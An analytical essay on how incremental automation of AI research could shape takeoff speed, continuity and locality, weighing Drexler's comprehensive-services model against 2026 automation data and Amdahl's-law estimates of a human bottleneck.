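# Takeoff Dynamics of Broad, Incremental AI Research Automation

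## Research services, automation and takeoff

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, and AI R&D automation is the transfer of that work from people to AI systems. Unlike the automation of accountancy, for example, it can reinforce itself, because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. A takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people at research to AI that far surpasses them. Researchers disagree about how long a takeoff would last, whether it would come in jumps, and whether a single project would get far ahead of all the others.

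Early writing on the subject mostly pictured one machine that rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He expected many separate tools to take over AI research one task at a time, until together they could do everything that people had expected of the single machine.

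### The tasks of AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs, build simulated environments for training, and collect or generate data. The report also counts the design and manufacture of better hardware as part of AI research, to the extent that it improves AI.

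*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a more detailed list, modelled on O\*NET, the standard catalogue of what workers do in about 1,000 American occupations. It has more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a grade from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. At grade 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the task while a person directs it closely and combines the pieces. At grade 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At grade 5, AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

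Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and none of it had reached autonomy. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 entries. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The exact share therefore depends on a Claude model's grading of work involving Claude models. The rise is harder to attribute to a lenient grader, at least if the same grader scored both months, because leniency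 would have raised the February figure too.

An average like this hides large differences between tasks. Automation is furthest along in writing code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. An automated reviewer also reads every proposed change, and Anthropic's test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. But results vary even within engineering. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

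AI models run experiments well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a less formal sign of the same change. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Longer tasks still needed people, with at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

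Making data and judging results overlap, because much of the data now consists of AI outputs that another AI has graded. Toner and colleagues describe language models filtering training data and grading solutions at massive scale, work that once took human judgement. One employee of a leading company told the workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have built. People still do most of the work of deciding what an experiment's results mean and whether to trust them.

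The evidence on whether AI can propose good research ideas is mixed. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, using thousands of dollars of computing.

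These results conflict less than they seem to. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents' findings did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were very good at improving a score. Finding a method of lasting value is a different skill, and the models mostly lacked it in Owen and Bye's test, which used only one published method.

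Choosing what to work on had shifted to AI least of all. OpenAI sorted its agents' text using Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weak evidence on its own, because plans are short whoever writes them. But OpenAI also states that its people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and Britain's AI Security Institute gives the same account of the industry in its *Technical primer*, from the end of November 2026.

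None of these numbers cover chip design. The developers measured work on models, and the hardware tasks that Epoch AI classifies as "run" involve keeping large clusters of chips working. The 26% figure therefore doesn't measure how much hardware work AI has taken over.

### Services and general capability

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which preceded the report of the same name, he added that a service takes bounded time and resources. The standard example is translation, where the system receives text in one language, produces text in another, and is then finished. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry or history to do this well, but it would still only be translating. Services also use other services, just as a travel website uses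 separate programs for maps and payments.

For Drexler, general intelligence lies in the ability to develop new capabilities, an ability he treats as one more service. Most accounts instead place it in a single system that can do, or learn to do, anything. Suppose an engineering firm wants an AI system that designs aircraft parts, and none exists. One service interprets the request and asks the firm about anything unclear. Another suggests ways to build the system, others write and train it, and others test it and try to break it. Once the firm is using the system, a monitoring service collects its faults and passes them back for the next version. Together, these services have produced a new one that none of them could have produced alone, and the new service cannot itself build AI systems.

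If a set of services can do this for any request, the set is general even though no member of it is. Drexler calls this general capacity "a pool of functionality" and denies that it is a thing or an agent. In the talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Drexler calls the coverage "asymptotic", admittedly abusing the mathematical term, to mean that services keep growing in scope and skill towards doing everything, with no particular day on which they become complete. Agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals, are among the products in this scheme, as with self-driving cars, but they need not be what advances AI research.

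This rests on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, and in humans the same mind does both. In AI the two are easy to separate. A developer can gather experience from thousands of copies of a system, train a better version centrally and deploy it as fixed software. The system being improved can therefore be different from the system that improves it.

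In late 2026, one model, Claude, writes Anthropic's code, reviews it, runs experiments on it and grades the results, so it could be seen as a generalist rather than a set of separate tools. Drexler's definition of AI services allows for this because it classifies AI by the function performed, whatever machinery performs it, and Drexler expected complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". But little evidence could count against so flexible a definition. Drexler's more substantive claim is that the work of making better AI can stay spread over many systems directed by people and firms, and never needs to be concentrated in one system that improves itself.

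### Speed, continuity and locality

People who argue about takeoff often use "fast" or "slow" to describe three separate things: speed, continuity and locality. Speed is clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries and "fast" for one of minutes to days. Continuity is the absence of sudden jumps away from earlier trends. Locality is the degree to which one project leaves the rest of the world behind, rather than many systems and firms advancing together. Some writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a continuous one, which can mislead readers because a continuous takeoff might still happen quickly.

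A takeoff can be both fast and continuous, as an invented example shows. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles in four months, about the recent pace Anthropic cites for the length of task AI can complete, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold rise, then take about 18 months, instead of 40 at a steady pace. The tenth doubling takes about 16 days. The curve never jumps, and anyone who had plotted the early doublings could have forecast the later ones.

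A takeoff could be slow but discontinuous. In a hypothetical case, AI reaches the level of human researchers and then barely improves for fifteen years because nobody has found a necessary idea. A new training method then multiplies performance tenfold within a month. After twenty more years of little progress, a second idea with an equally large effect completes the takeoff. The whole process takes thirty-five years, yet nobody could have predicted either jump from the earlier trend. Something somewhat similar has happened on a smaller scale. Anthropic names the Transformer, the design behind current language models, as one of the few paradigm-shifting ideas in AI's recent history, and observes that such ideas come years apart, with incremental work between them.

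Locality varies independently of both. A dozen firms could go through the 18-month takeoff within weeks of each other by copying each other's methods and hiring each other's staff. One firm could go through it alone if it kept the decisive methods secret. A single government project might even pull ahead of everyone else over thirty years if nobody else could get the chips.

Whether progress looks continuous depends partly on how it is measured. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A task enters that count only when it moves from grade 3 to grade 4, and in August nearly two thirds of the work was at grade 3. With so many tasks just below the threshold, a smooth rise in ability can move many of them past it at once. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, responding to the same chart, warned against inferring automation from delegation,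 faster progress from automation, and an explosion from faster progress. He expects no discontinuity even if AI does every task that anyone can specify, because people would still do the work between the tasks.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI ability surges abruptly over small sets of tasks ("crashing waves") or grows more evenly across tasks ("rising tides"). Workers in ordinary American jobs supplied over 17,000 evaluations of what AI could do on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from those jobs. They found little evidence of crashing waves. This is a useful baseline, but it concerns the economy at large, and a feedback loop inside AI research could behave differently.

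How abrupt a takeoff looks also depends on the observer's position. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies, and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to operate in the world. Progress that staff would see as a steep but unbroken curve would look like a jump to everyone else.

The oldest statement of the idea treats all three axes as one. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

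Good described a single machine and what would happen once it existed, which suggests a local, abrupt and perhaps fast takeoff. Drexler described a similar feedback loop without a single machine at its centre, but did not assume it would be slow. As AI took over more research tasks, Drexler expected the loop to tighten towards a pace with "no obvious limits". By late 2026, AI was taking over research unevenly, task by task, in several companies at once. If many systems automate research this way, how fast would the takeoff be, would it stay continuous, and could one project still pull away from the rest?

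## Drexler's case for recursive but continuous improvement

Drexler begins by arguing that if advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, they will do the same for the AI research tasks that people still do, since those are human tasks too.

Drexler considered this relatively uncontroversial, and the conclusion does follow from the premises. A sceptic can reject it by denying the first premise, for example by holding that AI will never be able to do some human work. But Drexler was mainly writing for people who already expected superintelligence. Anyone who expects Good's ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes people at every intellectual activity, already accepts that AI can do AI research. Drexler's point to them was that AI will be able to do some research tasks well before it can do all of them, and that developers won't wait for the rest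 before using it.

The argument does much less to show that the process will be gradual. Its first premise already describes the process as "incremental", and the conclusion repeats this. Someone who expects a single breakthrough to produce a machine that can do everything would agree that AI can eventually automate all human tasks, and would reject only the claim that this will happen bit by bit. None of the three steps gives a reason to reject that view. The case for continuity has to come from facts about how AI research works.

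Automating every research task might also fall short of automating research, because somebody has to choose the tasks and combine the results. Drexler replies in the later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that coordinating the tools "is itself a task". This meets the objection but makes the first premise harder to accept, because the premise now covers deciding which research is worth doing. In 2026, AI developers had delegated that decision to AI less than any other part of research.

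### Recursion without a starting point

Drexler called the resulting process "asymptotically recursive" improvement. It is recursive because the products of AI research become tools for more AI research. For instance, a better training method produces a better coding model, which helps researchers develop the next training method. Drexler used "asymptotically" loosely, to mean that the human share of this work shrinks towards zero.

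In the 2018 talk, Drexler described how the human share of the work would shrink. At first, AI speeds up the implementation of people's ideas. People then do less of the labour and contribute higher-level ideas. Eventually the process needs fewer and fewer human ideas. Over the same period, people move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results.

Drexler expected automated AI research to be as spread out as the research community of 2019, with no single place where the field improves itself and no point at which a machine starts improving itself. He measured its progress by the yield per unit of human effort, which could rise "without obvious bound". If a hypothetical project once needed 1,000 hours of human work, 100 hours remain when AI does 90% of it, 10 hours at 99%, and one hour at 99.9%. The yield per human hour grows tenfold at each of the last two steps,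 although the final step changes the automated share by less than a percentage point. This yield doesn't measure speed, because a project that includes a three-month training run takes at least three months whether people spend 100 hours on it or one.

Drexler thought the process was under way by 2017. Some programs used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its attempts, to combine the building blocks of neural networks into better designs than people had produced. Others searched for improved versions of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Others chose hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training starts. Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters would need human judgement. He replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" A DeepMind paper then showed an automated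 method outperforming people at the task.

These were narrow achievements by the standards of 2026. A person defined the space of possible designs and the program searched it. Drexler expected people to keep defining such spaces for some time. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models, people supplied the problem and the scoring rubric but not the experiments. They were contributing at a higher level, as Drexler had expected.

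### Reasons to expect continuity

Drexler expects continuity mainly because the tasks of AI research are only loosely connected. His examples include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything. A laboratory can therefore automate one task when a good enough tool appears and leave the others as they are, so each change affects only part of the process.

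In 2018, for example, Drexler judged that AI had become superhuman at designing neural networks, a core part of AI development, but added that this was "not revolutionizing the world". The most important new design of the period, the Transformer, came from human researchers in 2017. Superhuman search was useful within a space of designs that people had defined, but people still had to take the larger step of finding a new kind of design.

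In Drexler's model, the feedback also needs no special event to start it, and its mechanisms were already operating weakly in 2019. The older picture has a clear before and after, because takeoff begins only when a conceptual breakthrough lets a machine improve itself.

I think Drexler's best argument is about the order in which abilities arrive. A system that could improve itself would have to be good at AI development. Its weaker predecessors would be fairly good at it too, and developers would already be using them for ordinary research. By the time anyone could build the self-improving system, the rest of the field would have been using similar abilities for a while. The new system would therefore have to advance faster than a field already sped up by AI, rather than one that relied on unaided people.

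Drexler also argued from precedent that large successes and failures rarely come before smaller ones. Small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did. AI systems learned to read handwritten digits, then to classify photographs, and only later to interpret the view from a self-driving car. Researchers tend to quickly follow up on any surprising ability a system shows, which makes it harder for a large ability to develop unnoticed.

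From this Drexler concluded that there "need be no technological discontinuities" on the way to thorough automation. He thought people had become complacent because they believed a breakthrough was necessary and could see that nobody was close to one. If ordinary automation could produce the same result, serious risks might arrive sooner than they expected.

### A direction without a rate

Drexler stated that his model makes no assumptions about how quickly AI takes over research tasks, or in what order. Epoch AI's catalogue lists more than sixty such tasks. AI would take more than sixty years to take them all over at one a year, or a little over a year at one a week, and both fit Drexler's model equally well. He allowed for "explosively-fast progress" as a limiting case. He also left open whether research would stay spread across many groups or become concentrated in a leader.

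People who share Drexler's starting point disagree widely about speed. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI models will become central to their own development, but predicts progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve because of friction, with more waste and repetition as developers add computing power and agents. Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on also disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was.

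*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists as one insight of Drexler's recent writing that recursive improvement looks "much more inevitable" than recursive self-improvement. This seems right about where AI development is heading. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which it considers neither achieved nor inevitable. The process Drexler describes can continue for years without reaching that point.

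Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates AI research. Drexler's three steps don't answer this objection because they reason in the opposite direction, from the assumption that AI can automate all human tasks to the conclusion that it can automate research.

One part of Drexler's report does bear on speed. He compared the computing power that AI systems needed for narrow tasks in 2017 with the share of the human brain that similar tasks might occupy. His reference machine cost about $150,000 and performed 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, or 1 PFLOP/s. For each task he divided the estimated share of brain activity by the share of the machine:

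R = (share of brain activity) ÷ (share of machine capacity)

If R is greater than 1, the machine has more capacity than the brain, as far as that task can show.

| Task at human speed | Operations per second | Share of machine | Assumed share of brain | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying 10 images a second | 10¹⁰ | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Transcribing live speech | 10⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
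| Translating a sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The brain shares are rough judgements, since nobody can measure how much of the brain does exactly what a speech-recognition program does. But they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. For speech, R falls below 1 only if transcription uses less than a millionth of the brain's activity. The choice of tasks is a more serious problem, because neural networks already did all three well in 2017, and the abilities that machines still lacked might need far more computing. Drexler thought in 2023 that language models had strengthened his conclusion, because they extended the comparison to more obviously intellectual work.

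If the estimate is right, hardware will not hold back the first software with broadly human abilities. Such software could run faster than people as soon as it existed, on machines that many laboratories could afford. Drexler accepted that in this situation, known as a hardware overhang, "the potential for swift change will be unprecedented". An overhang also gives an improvement in software more scope to produce a sudden jump, which makes it harder to use his report as evidence that takeoff will be smooth.

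### Whether jumps are unnecessary or unlikely

Drexler described a path to advanced AI without discontinuities. This shows that a discontinuity isn't necessary, but one could still happen, because developers might leave that path if they found a faster one.

Drexler did argue that one such alternative, an agent that rewrites itself, would be slower. He considered it strictly harder to build than a set of tools that help people build AI, so the tools should arrive first. This is a reasonable argument against one kind of jump, but it doesn't apply to a discovery that happens to improve many abilities at once. Ordinary, partly automated research could make such a discovery without any machine improving itself, and more automation might even make such discoveries more frequent. Drexler himself treated existing trends both as an anchor for projections and as the setting in which "trend-breaking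 developments" might occur.

The argument from precedent has a similar weakness, as one of Drexler's own examples shows. He pointed out that low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions. The first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, initially produced about half a watt. The first atomic bomb, in July 1945, released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, while the largest conventional bombs of the war were equivalent to less than ten tons. The physicists had plenty of warning, but the destructive power of a single bomb still jumped by a factor of thousands. This is consistent with Drexler's claim that after many impressive surprises, an enormous one "would not be enormously surprising". That claim is about how well prepared the developers would be, and it allows for a sudden leap in the ability itself.

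Drexler may be claiming only that no discontinuity is needed. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together two years of his essays, he describes the work as conditional analysis, not prediction, and says he doesn't know which possibilities will become real or when, though some of his other writing is bolder.

### Language models and the later essays

The 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he thought its general account of AI development had held up well, although the technology was very different from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. AI was contributing to AI development mainly by generating training data for other language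 models and giving feedback on their answers.

The report had argued that packing many abilities into one system would be more complicated than combining separate services. Drexler conceded that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because they showed how one system could hold a broad range of abilities. He also conceded that, given these models, general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. In his defence, he noted that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and that strongly recursive improvement in basic research had not yet happened.

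Drexler returned to the subject in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in his online series *AI Prospects*. He describes AI as removing friction from research. Researchers once worked out by hand the derivatives needed to train each family of models, until software such as Theano automated the mathematics and made neural networks accessible to many more people. Better methods of choosing hyperparameters often cut the search to a tenth or less of the work that simple trial and error required. An improvement in a shared activity such as coding or tracking experiments helps many areas of research at once. As these improvements add up, researchers can attempt more ambitious projects, some of which produce better tools.

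Drexler describes the pattern as "a gradual accumulation of capabilities, not sudden systemic leaps". Yet he also says that automating those derivatives, together with large datasets and graphics chips, set off the deep learning revolution. A modest improvement in tools can have a large effect when the other ingredients are ready. Drexler is also more confident about the outcome in the essay than in the report. He now considers the complete automation of research tasks a question of "timelines, not outcomes", which leaves the rate as open as it was in 2019.

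*The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* considers how this affects the choice of projects. Few research groups try to combine many components into one complex system, because it takes years of expert work. Drexler expects automation to cut this to months or weeks and to narrow the gap between hard and easy projects. The main question would then be which systems to build first. He also argues that a team can discover that a problem has become easy only by working on it, since one more insight or faster piece of code might be all that was missing. This is in tension with the earlier claim that researchers find surprising abilities quickly. If nobody is working on a problem, the means of solving it can accumulate for some time, and the eventual solution will look sudden.

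### Could the last tasks fall together?

The move to general models weakens the argument from loosely connected tasks. In Drexler's 2019 account, a better chip-design tool did not improve the tool that wrote benchmarks. When one model does both jobs, a new version can improve both at once, so progress on the two tasks is no longer independent, even though the tasks are as separate as before.

Suppose people still do ten research tasks, each requiring a certain level of ability, and a new general model raises AI's level from 70 to 80. If the ten requirements are spread evenly from 73 to 100, in steps of three, the new model can do three of the tasks, but if eight of them lie between 70 and 80, it can do eight. As with the automation grades at Anthropic, a steady improvement in the model can produce a jump in automation if the remaining tasks require similar levels of ability. Drexler's claim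 that automation narrows differences in difficulty is about whole projects, but if something similar holds for the tasks within them, their requirements are more likely to be close together.

The evidence from 2026 so far suggests otherwise. General models have remained much better at some research tasks than others, as OpenAI's figures for training-run checks and inference software showed. Drexler says the platform "rises together, though unevenly". This unevenness makes it less likely that the remaining tasks will all be automated at once, though a few easily could be.

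Even if bottlenecks in research are removed one at a time, removing the last may matter far more than removing those before it. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler writes that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them "would mean a revolution". Suppose AI can run and analyse a round of experiments in a day, but people meet once a week to choose the next round. Making the AI faster barely helps, because the next round can't start until the meeting. If AI also chooses the experiments, while people set goals and monitor from outside the loop as Drexler proposed, a round takes one day instead of seven, so automating one more task makes research seven times faster.

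## The automated share of research and the human bottleneck

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share, so the remaining parts eventually limit the overall speed. The same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, applies to research that AI has partly taken over, where a slow step such as a weekly meeting can hold back the rest of the work.

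### How the human remainder limits speed

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours of human work. The automated share, a, is the fraction of that work that AI now does, counted in the hours it used to take people, and s is how many times faster AI does it. People still need 100 × (1 − a) hours for their part, and AI needs 100 × a/s hours for the rest. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

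speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does half of a 100-hour project ten times as fast as humans would, the project takes 50 hours of human work and 5 hours of AI work, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast.

| Automated share (a) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When 50% of research is automated, even infinitely fast AI saves only the last 5 hours. While people still do much of the work, better AI speeds up research only a little, which also weakens the feedback from research to better AI.

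Near full automation this reverses. If AI takes no time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − a), so halving the human share doubles it. Going from 50% to 51% automation raises the speed-up from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. If the automated share rises by five percentage points every quarter, the speed-up is 5 at 80%, 6.7 at 85%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. A quarter later, at 100%, only the speed of AI limits it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that automating a final bottleneck could therefore accelerate progress dramatically but hardly show up in statistics on automation.

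How sharply research speeds up as the last tasks are automated depends on s, the speed of AI relative to people. If AI is only ten times faster, automating the last 1% of the work raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 10, which few people would notice. If AI is a hundred times faster, the same step raises it from about 50 to 100. A late surge therefore requires AI that is already extremely fast at everything else. AI may never be that fast at research that includes long training runs.

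### When people and tasks adjust

Amdahl's law describes a project whose steps follow one another. It also describes a team's output, but only if people can move to the work that remains. Suppose a team has five engineers who write code and five scientists who design and interpret experiments, all fully occupied. If AI takes over all the coding, the scientists can still handle only as many experiments as before, so output doesn't rise. Once the engineers have learned the scientists' work, the ten of them can handle twice as many experiments, which is the twofold speed-up that Amdahl's law predicts. Retraining takes time, and some good engineers may never be good at choosing experiments, so the gain could come well after the automation.

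The law is too pessimistic in another respect, because it allows no trade between tasks. In practice a researcher who can run experiments almost for free may test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one is best, so cheap experiments partly replace judgement. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when one kind of work can't replace another at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies a standard formula for this to AI research. In the notation used above, and if people divide their time as well as possible, it is:

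speed-up = [a × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − a)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ = 0, both exponents become −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches s^a, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

| Elasticity (σ) | a = 50%, s = 10 | a = 50%, no limit on s | a = 90%, s = 10 | a = 90%, no limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.8 | 100 |
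| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling | 7.9 | no ceiling |

Substitution makes a moderate difference when AI is ten times faster and a far larger one when AI is extremely fast, since at σ = 0.5 the ceiling on the speedup is the square of the one given by Amdahl's law. Much of the disagreement about a human bottleneck is therefore about σ, which nobody has measured well. σ may also change, because testing ten ideas can substitute for judgement only until the researcher runs out of computing power or ideas worth testing.

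Automation also creates human work. People have to write instructions, read results, fix mistakes and spend time passing work to and from AI systems. Suppose this adds 5 hours to a project that used to take 100. With 90% of the old work automated and infinitely fast AI, people spend 15 hours instead of 10, and the speed-up is 6.7 instead of 10. At 99%, they spend 6 hours instead of 1, and the speed-up is 17 instead of 100. A small amount of new work has little effect when the automated share is low but reduces the speed-up greatly as that share nears 100%, so it could flatten the steep part of the curve.

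### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much labour uplift this implied, meaning how many times as much research labour the company effectively had because of AI. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, AI helps with nothing else, and σ is 1, then eight times the code implies an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

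This result barely depends on σ, which is surprising given how much σ mattered above, because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, not how fast they could produce it. If code were a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers would spend only 17% of their hours coding, and writing eight times as much code in that time would require coding 23 times faster. If code were an excellent substitute (σ = 3), they would spend 95% of their time coding and would need to code only 4.2 times faster. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

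The estimate depends heavily on the share of time coding used to take. Kwa chose 50% as roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. With σ at 1, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

Kwa also argues that the code figures rule out a strict bottleneck. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of code and thought, researchers who no longer had to spend time on code could spend all their time thinking. They would then do twice as much thinking as before and could use only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

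That argument works only if the extra code was worth writing. METR's own staff have used AI for work nobody would have done by hand, such as building a visualiser for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten open-source developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by the central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, this correction lowers the uplift from between 2.3 and 2.7 to between 1.8 and 2.1.

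Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 and thinks one below 2 is unlikely, though others at METR disagree. The main reason for doubt is that the model bases the value of code on people's decision to write it. Researchers who write code because it has become easy or fun could produce eight times as much even if judgement remained a strict bottleneck. Kwa considers this possibility, but counting lines of code can't show how common it is.

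Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a similar point about the share of code that AI writes. It guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate low-value code with little effort. One reader objected that developers at good companies remain responsible for what they merge, so this explanation would require a large drop in the quality of merged code. But Amdahl's law puts a similar limit on the speed-up even if every line is valuable. If coding took half of an engineer's time and AI does 90% of it, the automated share of the engineer's work is 45%, and the speed-up is at most about 1.8 times.

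Labour uplift is also larger than the resulting speed-up in AI progress, because research needs computing power as well. Using one estimate of how much labour matters, Kwa converts an uplift of 2.8 into progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR later studied Anthropic and estimated recent progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

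### Measuring the automated share

The automated share is hard to measure because it compares the work AI does now with the hours people would have needed to do it, and nobody records hours that people didn't work. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of automation and its effects, to be used together because each can be misleading.

The proposed time-tracking software would show how researchers divide their days. A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. But the logs record current hours, whereas the automated share is based on how long tasks took before automation. If AI does half of a 100-hour project ten times faster, its part takes 5 of the 55 hours the project now requires, or 9%, even though the automated share is 50% because that part used to take 50 of the 100 hours.

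Researchers can also estimate their own gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about its earlier study. In that study, AI slowed developers by about 20%, but they believed it had sped them up by 20%. In Anthropic's staff survey in March 2026, the median estimate was a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward interpretation, that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical employees had no AI but worked four times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a gain that large requires AI to do at least 75% of the work staff did before, however fast the AI is.

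Anthropic's grades from August are consistent with very different speed-ups, depending on how much AI involvement counts as automation. If the automated share, measured in human time, were only the 26% of work that Claude led, the speed-up could be at most 1.35x. But if Claude tripled the speed of all the work on which it at least collaborated, which was more than 90% of the total, the speed-up would be about 2.5x. The tripling is an invented but plausible figure. A single percentage for automation leaves out the help that AI gives with tasks that people still lead.

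Researchers have also tried to measure time saved directly. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures are closer to s than to the overall speed-up, since they cover only tasks that staff gave to Claude Code. They can also include hours saved on tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

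A fixed task avoids that problem because everybody does the same job, so nobody can look productive by choosing easier or less useful work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for further training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. The task also had a clear score to improve, and AI is strongest on tasks like that.

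Company accounts offer more indirect evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to computing. This share should rise as companies replace salaries with spending on AI, but it also rises whenever a company trains a larger model. Headcount can mislead in the opposite direction. A company that is automating quickly might hire more researchers, because each extra person is worth more while people are the bottleneck. Controlled tests of AI capabilities might give an earlier warning, but they show how much a company could automate rather than how much it has.

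### Where people were still needed

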